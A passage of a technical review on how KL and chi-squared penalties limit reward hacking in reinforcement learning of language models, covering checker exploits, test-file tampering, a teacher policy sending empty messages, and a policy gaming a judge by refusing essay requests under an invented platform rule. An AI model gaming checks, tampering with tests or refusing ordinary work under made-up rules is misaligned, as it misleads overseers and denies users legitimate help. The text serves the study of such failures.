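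The guarantee has practical limits. $K$ grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, because people almost always choose the better of two very unequal responses, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the ideal penalised policy. The best coefficient depends on the policies' coverage and true reward, which the developer doesn't know.

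The difference between the penalties is easiest to see in the best policies they produce. Following Huang and colleagues, define the penalty as $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence, which makes small movements cost about the same as under a KL penalty. For a single prompt, a chi-squared penalty alone gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\max\!\left(0,\;1+\frac{U(y)-\nu}{\beta}\right)$$

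where the constant $\nu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and $R$, Huang and colleagues show that their combined penalty caps the increase at roughly $1+R/\beta$ times, compared with up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times under a KL penalty.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. If their true rewards are 0, 1 and −3, the reference model's average true reward is 0.26.

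| $\beta$ | Probability of C, KL | True reward, KL | Probability of C, χ² | True reward, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | −1.45 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | −2.96 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | −3.00 | 0.42 | −0.68 |

With the best $\beta$ for each, the true reward reaches 0.29 under the KL penalty and 0.63 under the chi-squared penalty. When the penalty is strong enough that no probability reaches zero, the formula implies that the true reward changes by exactly the covariance of $U$ and $V$ under the reference model, divided by $\beta$, so the policy improves if the two are positively correlated. The last row shows that a positive correlation is not enough when the penalty is too weak. Chi-squared divergence widens the range of safe coefficients, but a developer can still choose one outside it.

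### Bounded rewards

The heavy-tail failure occurs only when proxy rewards have no practical upper limit, so bounding the reward removes it. If every proxy reward lies between 0 and $B$, the average cannot rise by more than $B\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which is close to zero when the KL divergence is small enough. To be useful, the bound must not be much larger than ordinary rewards. A limit of 1,000 would leave the rare exploit untouched, while clipping at 5 would cut its contribution to the average from 10 to 0.05.

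Clipping rewards can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where rare large gains and losses are part of what the owner cares about. If its rewards were clipped, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a bad loss from a ruinous one.

Other failures remain even when clipping does no harm. All the rewards in the table above are between −3 and 3, and the KL penalty still led to a worse policy than the reference model. RLVR often uses an even narrower range, with a reward of 1 for an answer that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. Suppose the reference model cannot solve a problem but has a one-in-a-million chance of writing something that fools the checker. With $\beta=0.05$, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, and produces it 99.8% of the time. If the reference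 model could already solve the problem 30% of the time, correct answers would get the same boost, and the exploit would appear only about three times in a million.

A chi-squared penalty with the same $\beta$ would let the exploit on the unsolvable problem grow only about 21-fold, to 21 in a million. It would limit a rare correct answer just as strongly. If the reference model finds the right solution once in a thousand attempts, the best policy under the chi-squared penalty finds it about 2% of the time, while the best policy under the KL penalty finds it almost every time. Neither penalty does much to limit exploits that the reference model already produces often, because neither divergence rises much when a policy uses them more.

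## Exploits the starting model already produces

When the reward is only 0 or 1, as in much of RLVR, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the exact change in the probability of an exploit that the reference model already produces often.

### The filter result

Under that formula, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Two responses to the same prompt with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the odds between them stay as they were:

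$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\qquad\text{whenever } r(y)=r(y')$$

An exploit that fools the checker earns the same reward of 1 as a correct answer, so the coefficient $\beta$ cancels and the strength of the penalty does not affect the odds between the two.

Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly in 30% of attempts, exploits the checker in 10% and fails in 60%.

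| | Correct | Exploit | Fails | Exploit's share of rewarded answers | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% | 0 |
| Best policy, $\beta=1$ | 48% | 16% | 36% | 25% | 0.12 |
| Best policy, $\beta=0.5$ | 62% | 21% | 17% | 25% | 0.39 |
| Best policy, $\beta=0.25$ | 73% | 24% | 3% | 25% | 0.78 |
| As $\beta$ approaches 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0.92 |

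A developer would get the policy in the last row by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding those that fail the check. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as the simplest way to adjust a model's output without retraining it. Filtering keeps every response that passes, including any that exploit the check.

The penalty also discourages removing the exploit. A policy that always answered correctly would also earn a reward of 1, but its KL divergence would be $\ln(1/0.3)=1.20$ nats instead of 0.92. The two policies would score equally without a penalty, but any KL penalty favours the one that exploits the checker a quarter of the time over the one that never does. The chi-squared penalty from the previous section has the same weakness, because it also gives equally rewarded responses the same multiplier.

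To change the odds, a developer has to change the reward. If a second check catches the exploit half the time, the exploit's average reward falls to 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy then produces one exploit for every 445 correct answers, instead of one for every three. Once the two responses earn different rewards, a stronger penalty keeps the exploit more common. At $\beta=0.5$, the best policy still produces one exploit for every eight correct answers.

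The result holds for each prompt separately but may not show in totals over many prompts. Suppose a model passes an easy prompt 90% of the time, always honestly, and a hard prompt 10% of the time, using an exploit in half of those passes. Exploits then make up 5% of its rewarded answers. If training raises both pass rates to 100% without changing the mix of honest passes and exploits on either prompt, exploits make up 25%. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that training had amplified the exploit fivefold.

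If the checker accepts every correct answer, the filter result also implies that the best penalised policy is at least as accurate as the reference model on every prompt. Accuracy can still fall in actual training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose correctness fell while its reward from an imperfect checker rose, and an audit-based correction that reversed the trend. Filtering alone cannot explain that fall unless the checker also rejected some correct answers.

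### Inherited and amplified exploits

Training left exploits as common as before in some experiments and made them more common in others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) reviews both sets of findings. As evidence that exploits are inherited from the base model, it cites *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a comparison of leaky and hardened test suites for programming problems whose plan was published before its results. By Li, Pandey and Chen's account, the base model already wrote the wrong programs that appeared after training, and rewarded wrong programs did not become more common on individual tasks.

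*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify an exploit the starting model already produces. The task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model works with two files, one for the solution and one for the test, so it can pass with a wrong expression by tampering with the test. According to Li and colleagues, hacking demonstrations that made up about 1% of the supervised data were enough for reinforcement learning to amplify this exploit.

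*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with hacking in 10% of the demonstrations, and a policy trained only on the test result quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, brought accuracy close to that of a policy trained on the true reward, with very little hacking. This remedy follows from the filter result, since the second reward can distinguish an exploit from a correct answer when both earn the same test reward. According to the paper, the method may not always work and depends on demonstrations that contain good behaviour.

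### A multiplication task with a flawed checker

Li and colleagues studied what determines whether inheritance or amplification occurs, using a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Their policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplies two digits from 2 to 9. There are 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, the strings from 00 to 99. For each prompt, the checker accepts the correct product and one designated wrong string.

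The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string that the checker accepted. At one extreme, each of the 64 prompts had its own string, and at the other, all 64 shared one. They call the share of prompts on which the checker accepts a given wrong string its universality, $u$, which ranged from $1/64$ to $1$. The checker made the same number of errors in every condition.

Supervised training on deliberately imperfect targets, which put 3% of the probability on wrong strings that the reward accepts, produced a base model that was right 44% of the time. Exploits made up 12.8% of its rewarded answers, averaged over prompts. Reinforcement learning then ran for 400 steps with no KL penalty. If it had only removed unrewarded answers, the exploits' share would have stayed at 12.8%. Instead, the average share over ten runs fell to 2.5% at $u=1/64$, where true accuracy was 97.4%,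 and rose to 16.0% at $u=1$, where true accuracy was 84.0%. The rise at $u=1$ is uncertain because the ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, and their median of 11% was below the starting share.

The explanation is that the prompts share weights. Suppose the wrong string is 37. Where the checker accepts 37, it scores above the policy's average, so the update makes it more likely, and some of that change carries over to other prompts. Where the checker rejects 37, the update makes it less likely, and that carries over too. If 37 is equally likely on every prompt, every prompt has the same pass rate $V$, and all prompts affect each other equally, then the net push on 37 is proportional to

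$$u\,(1-V)-(1-u)\,V=u-V$$

At a pass rate of 0.5, a string that the checker accepts on 10% of prompts gets a push of −0.4, and one that it accepts on 90% gets +0.4. Because the pass rate rises during training, a string accepted on 70% of prompts could gain probability early and lose it later.

Prompts are less uniform in a real model, so the researchers replace $u$ with the share of the string's probability that falls on prompts where the checker accepts it, weighted by how strongly the prompts affect each other. In another experiment, they fixed a base model that gave the wrong string similar probability on every prompt, and changed only where the checker accepted it. At every universality below 1, the shared policy suppressed the string more than a policy with separate parameters for each prompt did.

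The formula does not include the checker's overall error rate. When Li and colleagues varied universality and the error rate eightfold each, universality accounted for 43% of the variance in the exploit's log-odds change, and the error rate for 12%. The formula is only a rough guide. With measured values instead of the uniform ones, it predicted the direction of the change correctly for 93% of condition averages but only 70% of individual prompts. The influences it leaves out were about as large as those it includes.

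A control experiment supports the role of shared weights. When the researchers trained a separate copy of the base model for each prompt, the effect of universality almost disappeared. At $u=1$, the exploits' share fell by 9 percentage points and accuracy reached 95.9%.

### Step size and the KL penalty

Whether the exploits' share of rewarded answers rose or fell also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The table shows the average change in that share from the base model, in percentage points.

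| Learning rate | Separate wrong strings ($u=1/64$) | Same wrong string ($u=1$) | Final checker reward at $u=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | +33.1 | +65.1 | 0.319 |

In every row, exploits end higher when all prompts have the same wrong string. The smallest learning rates suppressed exploits at both extremes, a rate of 0.01 amplified them at both, and training broke down at 0.03. Exploits depended on universality in the same way with GRPO and with plain gradient descent, except at the largest learning rate for plain gradient descent, where training broke down. The main results above use a learning rate of 0.001 because Li and colleagues chose the smallest rate that came within 0.001 of the best checker reward.

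At $u=1$, the average change in the exploits' share ranges from 3 to 87 percentage points across the three middle rows, but their final rewards match to three decimal places, so a developer could not tell these runs apart from the final reward alone.

Small steps may therefore reduce reward hacking in some cases, which would support limiting updates. The evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues did not test clipping or any other update limit. They also fixed the number of steps at 400, so a smaller step size could also have reduced how far the policy moved in total, and the experiment does not separate the effect of step size from the effect of total movement.

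Adding a KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the filter result. With separate wrong strings, training without a penalty had almost eliminated the exploits, but raising $\beta$ to 0.3 returned their share to its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Most of that loss follows from the filter result, because a policy that gave only answers the checker accepts, in the base model's proportions, would be right about 87% of the time. The remaining 5 points presumably come from wrong answers that the checker rejects but the policy still gives because of the penalty.

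A KL penalty should help when training would otherwise amplify an exploit. The researchers ran their KL experiment only at a learning rate of 0.001, where average amplification was weak, so they did not test whether the penalty would have prevented the 60-point rise at 0.003.

One experiment tested two repairs to the checker, starting from a base model that produced both kinds of wrong string. The first repair stopped the checker from accepting the one wrong string it had accepted on all 64 prompts, and the second stopped it from accepting the 64 separate wrong strings. Each repair removed 64 errors, but at a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy reached 98.7% with the first and 90.9% with the second. At 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so neither the reward nor a count of the remaining errors would have revealed the difference.

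Li and colleagues suggest that universality could explain why earlier studies disagree. The errors in leaky test suites tend to be specific to one task, while tampering with the test file in *Countdown-Code* works on every problem. But nobody has measured universality in those studies. The leaky-suite study also found that the share of exploits held steady, whereas the small model suppressed exploits specific to one prompt.

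The experiment also differs greatly from training a production language model. Answers were two digits long, so an error common to many prompts had to be the same string, while a language model can carry out one exploit in many wordings. The researchers planted the exploits in supervised training, so the policy did not have to discover them. All the prompts came from one narrow task, and nobody knows how strongly the prompts in a large, varied training set affect one another. The experiment shows that shared weights can move a policy away from the filter result in either direction, but its percentages and step sizes should not be applied to large models.

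### Why an imitator gives probability to behaviour nobody showed

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that training the reference model only on the behaviour of trusted people is not enough to avoid inherited exploits. A model that predicts people from limited data has to give some probability to things they would never do, and reinforcement learning can increase that probability.

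Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, and a KL penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, but neither limits $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{trusted})$. Suppose the trusted people never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator's error is only 0.001 nats. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, within the range that Ziegler and colleagues used, but an infinite divergence from the trusted people.

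Cohen and colleagues then show that an ideal imitator would assign a relatively high probability to simple behaviour in new situations. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the demonstrators choose their actions. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Each hypothesis then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data.

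Take any program that predicts the demonstrators well, and add an instruction to switch to a reward-seeking strategy once some event $E$ has happened. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the new program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. As long as $E$ has never happened, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight. When $E$ does happen, the imitator still gives the strategy at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its probability. A policy that follows the strategy from then on has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

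$$\Delta\,\ln 2\ \text{nats}$$

for the rest of its run. With 20 extra bits this is 13.9 nats, whether the run lasts a hundred steps or a million. The policy can also imitate people until $E$ happens, which uses up none of its allowance.

More training data helps only by ruling out events that have already occurred. The researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They assume that strategies that earn nearly the highest possible reward are dangerous, for instance because an agent could secure its reward by taking control of how people assign it. A KL penalty would then have to rule those strategies out, and by their theorem, only a tight limit on the whole run could do so.

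### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher, using the open model Mixtral both as the reference model and as the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive each student reply was. They first tried an ordinary per-token KL penalty, but found it either too weak to stop a high-reward strategy or too strong to allow any learning. They then gave the policy a fixed KL allowance for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats over 256 tokens.

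With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. The policy used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns. Once the conversation contained several empty messages, the reference model also predicted more of them, so continuing used few additional nats. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher sent empty messages less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the conversations with those of the reference model and chose the reference model's 88.7% of the time against the 20-nat policies and 84.7% against the 10-nat ones.

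When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, empty messages remained about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with a limit of 20. The average divergence per token had halved, so a low average did not show that the model was behaving normally. The researchers recommend that developers track total divergence instead.

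The experiment is good evidence that a policy can diverge from the reference model once to start a simple pattern, then continue it with little further divergence. It is weaker evidence that the reference model overestimated how often people behave this way. Cohen and colleagues note that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. But Mixtral learned from a broad range of text, which may include broken transcripts with blank lines, and nobody measured how common these are. They also acknowledge that the experiment did not test one step of their argument, that strategies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple. The experiment used three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned too little.

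The theorem may be too loose to matter at the distances developers use. A switching instruction of 100 bytes is 800 bits, which gives a ceiling of 555 nats. A ceiling that high does not show that a limit of 10 nats on a single response would fail, though an agent working through a long session could accumulate 555 nats. Mixtral's silence took far fewer nats because it was much simpler than a planned search for reward. Real networks also only loosely resemble Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly.

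When Cohen and colleagues presented the work on the forum LessWrong, one reader questioned whether imitation is the weak point. The reader argued that if an agent can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, an imitator can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that rewards may extrapolate further, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. If so, keeping a policy close to human behaviour would rule out some of the most useful strategies along with the dangerous ones.

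### A pessimistic imitator

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a reference model based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its hypotheses. The pessimistic version keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. With three equally plausible hypotheses, the calculation looks like this:

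| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | |
| Bayesian average | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |

A policy that always took action C would be only 3.4 nats from the Bayesian average but infinitely far from the pessimistic imitator. If the set includes the true description of the demonstrators, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the true one. Limiting the policy's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator then also limits its divergence from the demonstrators, a guarantee that ordinary imitation lacks.

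The guarantee requires the true description to have some weight from the start. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post on the same kind of imitator, states this assumption openly. But that weight may be tiny. To keep the true description in the set with 99% probability, the threshold for including a hypothesis must be below 1% of its starting weight. If the shortest accurate description of a person takes 1,000 bits, the threshold is about $10^{-303}$. The set would then contain a vast number of hypotheses, and the agent would have to ask for help constantly while they disagree.

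The agent's requests for help become rarer with experience, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. The decline can still be slow. A probability that shrinks as $t^{-0.4}$ satisfies this condition, yet the agent would still ask for help on 0.4% of steps after a million steps.

Nobody has built such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the group might miss an important hypothesis. They also accept that keeping a policy near human behaviour could prevent it from reaching the highest performance.

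The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the demonstrators avoid. If trusted programmers sometimes write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, a perfect model of them will too. The filter result implies that the best policy under a KL penalty towards that model would keep the same share of such code among its rewarded answers.

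## Tests of the KL penalty on flawed judges and reward models

Two 2026 papers reached different conclusions about the KL penalty after training policies against scorers with exploitable flaws and measuring true quality separately. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that reward hacking persisted under KL penalties spanning a hundredfold range of strengths. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a single KL penalty kept a policy from gaming a small judge on school mathematics, though another method achieved better final accuracy.

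### Penalties that left reward hacking in place

Liu and colleagues studied language model judges, which read a response and return a score. Following the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, they used scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for true quality. The model scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. They then trained policies against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps and used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

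Some of the judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies trained against them eventually earned the maximum score of 9. All of the policies showed severe reward hacking by the end, with high scores from the training judge and low ones from gpt-oss-120b. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores generally peaked higher and declined later.

Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared training without the penalty to training with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and report similar reward hacking at every weight. They show the results only as curves, so small differences are hard to see. They also write that policies reached high judge rewards when the weight was above 0.01. This may be a mistake, since high rewards should be easier to reach under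 a weaker penalty.

The judge had high agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a test set, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring agreed slightly less, at 0.86, yet the gold scores of policies trained against it rose throughout training. Agreement on a fixed set of responses therefore did not predict whether gold score would keep rising when a policy was optimised against the judge.

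The rising gold score was also misleading. The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented platform rule that banned the request, wrote a marker for the end of its response, and then added a note praising the refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave these answers high scores, even though its scoring instructions told it to give adversarial text very poor marks. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake when it judged the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The policy scored 89.6%, and only OpenAI's o3 was listed above it.

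Experiments that use a model's score as the true reward can miss an exploit that works on both that model and the one supplying the training reward. Liu and colleagues did not test a KL penalty with reasoning judges. The refusal strategy emerged only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, so a penalty might have delayed it.

### A penalty that prevented most of the damage

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. The judge, another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled this score to run from 0 to 2 and added small rewards for formatting. They measured true quality as accuracy on test problems.

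Without any restriction, the smaller policy learned to fill its responses with extra brackets and new HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The table compares final accuracy after training with the judge and after training with a program that checked the answer. The figures for the smaller policy are averages over three runs.

| | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, answer check | 1.5B, answer check |
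|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restriction | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The larger policy failed almost completely without the penalty but made a real improvement with it. For the smaller policy, the penalty limited the judge's score but raised accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, about the standard deviation between unrestricted runs. When the reward was sound because a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy by 8 points.

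The comparison with gradient regularisation may be unfair to the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues took the penalty's weight of 0.05 from other experiments without tuning it for mathematics. They did not tune the strength of gradient regularisation either, but they tried two learning rates for that method and kept the higher one. The KL runs used the lower rate.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

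The weights of the two penalties are hard to compare because the rewards were on different scales, even though 0.05 is within the range that Liu and colleagues tested. GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt, but Ackermann and colleagues used a variant that skips this division.

The effect can be large. Suppose an exploit earns extra reward $\Delta$ and has probability $p$ under the reference model. Compared with staying at the reference model, always using it pays off when

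$$\ln\frac{1}{p}<\frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

The strongest penalty in the judge study may have been weaker than the one that worked on mathematics. On the mathematics task, the judge's score could add at most 2 to the reward, so a weight of 0.05 allows an exploit that adds up to 40 nats of KL divergence. For the judge study, suppose that the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5. A rise from 5 to 9 then counts as 8 units of reward, so a weight of 0.05 allows 160 nats, and even a weight of 0.1 allows 80. As the scores bunch together near 9, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward.

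However, 40 nats would still leave plenty of room for odd brackets and tags. The penalty on the mathematics task may have worked because training ended before the policy reached its optimum. If so, longer training could have produced the same exploit, but the researchers do not report testing this. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved the true reward no more than stopping early did. The mathematics results are compatible with that finding, since the unrestricted policy's accuracy peaked early and stopping training at the peak might have worked as well as the penalty.

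Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues is evidence that a KL penalty can do more than stop training early. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1-Nano also judged how often the policies' answers beat reference answers, and the researchers stopped every run early based on this win rate. The KL penalty still raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% at 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3 billion. Some of this gain could come from selection, because they tried two to five penalty weights and kept the best.

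The starting model's ability may also matter. A KL penalty favours honest answers over exploits with the same reward if the starting model produced the honest answers more often. The larger mathematics policy already solved 37.5% of problems before training, so it could earn high scores honestly without moving far. The smaller one gave correct answers only 3% of the time and gained little from the penalty. On open-ended instructions, an 8-billion-parameter policy may rarely have earned a 9 honestly, which would leave few honest answers for the penalty to favour over the exploit. This explanation fits all three results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the starting model's ability.

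Both groups put the penalty in the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so this choice cannot explain the disagreement. It might explain why even a weight of 0.1 had little effect in the judge study. With the KL estimate that GRPO normally uses, the penalty's downward push on a sampled token is proportional to

$$\beta\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}\right)$$

which never exceeds $\beta$, however unlikely the token was under the reference model. A token in a response one standard deviation above average gets an upward push of 1, ten times the maximum downward push at a weight of 0.1. If the penalty were part of the reward, the push would grow with the log-ratio.

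### How gradient regularisation works

Ackermann and colleagues start from a different goal: to let the policy move as far as it likes while keeping it where the proxy reward is accurate. Ideally, they would subtract the proxy's prediction error on the policy's current responses from the objective, but measuring that error would require new human comparisons throughout training. They use the gradient of the expected proxy reward $J$ instead:

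$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is long where a small change in the weights has a large effect on the proxy reward, so penalising its length steers training towards flat maxima, where such changes have little effect on it.

The link to accuracy depends on an assumption about exploits. The researchers suppose that the true reward changes gradually, so that two responses within a distance $\delta$ of each other differ by at most $L\delta$ in true reward. If the proxy scores of two such responses differ by more than some larger amount $K$, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair. The proxy's loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

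$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $K=3$ and $L\delta=0.5$, for example, the first factor is 0.22, so if a tenth of pairs are this sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.022. Under further assumptions, flat maxima in the weights make such pairs rare.

The argument that sharp maxima involve errors does not establish that flat maxima are accurate. A scorer that overrates a broad class of similar responses by the same amount has a flat maximum in the wrong place. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even cause reward hacking in that case, though they did not see this happen. Their proof also assumes continuous actions drawn from a bell curve, but language models choose discrete tokens, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two texts.

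The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp. The penalty works because noise in training keeps the weights slightly away from the top. Near a peak with curvature $a$, a weight that is off by $x$ has a gradient of size $a|x|$ and a penalty of $\gamma a^2x^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $x=0.1$, the penalty is 0.001 for a curvature of 1 and 0.1 for a curvature of 10. A sharp peak therefore needs noticeably more proxy reward than a flat one to score higher after the penalty.

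Each training step involves the following calculation:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm computes the gradient $g$ of the training loss, which is the negative of the expected reward.
2. It moves the weights a small distance along $g$, to $\theta+\varepsilon g$, which makes the policy slightly worse.
3. It computes a second gradient, $g'$, at the shifted weights, using the same responses.
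4. It restores the original weights and updates them with $g+\gamma(g'-g)/\varepsilon$.

The difference between the gradients measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of $g$. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the formula in the last step reduces to $g'$, and the policy learned from the gradient at slightly worse weights. Gradient regularisation adds little time because generating responses takes up most of each step. In one experiment, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularisation and 0.06 without.

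On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation had higher win rates than the KL penalty at all three model sizes, reaching 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. The researchers repeated the whole process twice more at 1.5 billion parameters, with new reward models, and gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty both times. On the mathematics task, the gradient norm grew as the unrestricted policy began to exploit the judge, which their theory predicts.

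A smaller experiment on summarising Reddit posts was less favourable to gradient regularisation. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a gold reward model as the judge, its best setting reached a win rate of 58.4%, while the paper reports 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty on the same task and policy size. The gradient regularisation runs used one seed each. They were meant to compare versions of the method, so their training may have differed from the KL runs in other ways.

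### Resetting the reference model

For that summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues' main method was the reference reset, which periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. They took it from ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning for reasoning. ProRL's developers reset the reference when progress stalled, because they thought the KL penalty had grown large enough to dominate the reward. Among earlier related methods, Elastic Reset (2023) periodically returned the policy to an average of its recent weights, and trust-region DPO applied reference resets to DPO.

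Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference every 200 steps by default instead of waiting for progress to stall. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference model | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
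| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The runs with resets used much larger KL weights, between 0.2 and 0.4 for the Pythia policies, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 for those with a fixed reference. In theory, resets should lead to the same best policy as a fixed reference with a proportionally smaller weight. After 1,200 steps, a policy trained with resets and a weight of 0.3 had a similar proxy reward to one trained with a fixed reference and a weight of 0.06, but its gold reward was significantly higher. A penalty that weakened after each round beat a fixed weight but not resets, so a weaker pull towards the starting model cannot fully explain the advantage of resets.

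They attribute this to each round ending on a flatter part of the reward. After a reset, the gradient grew briefly and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's error on the policy's current responses. The next round therefore started where the reward model was more accurate. The measurements fit this explanation but do not show that flatness made the reward model more accurate. A strong pull towards a recent policy also slows the policy's change within each round, which could help for other reasons.

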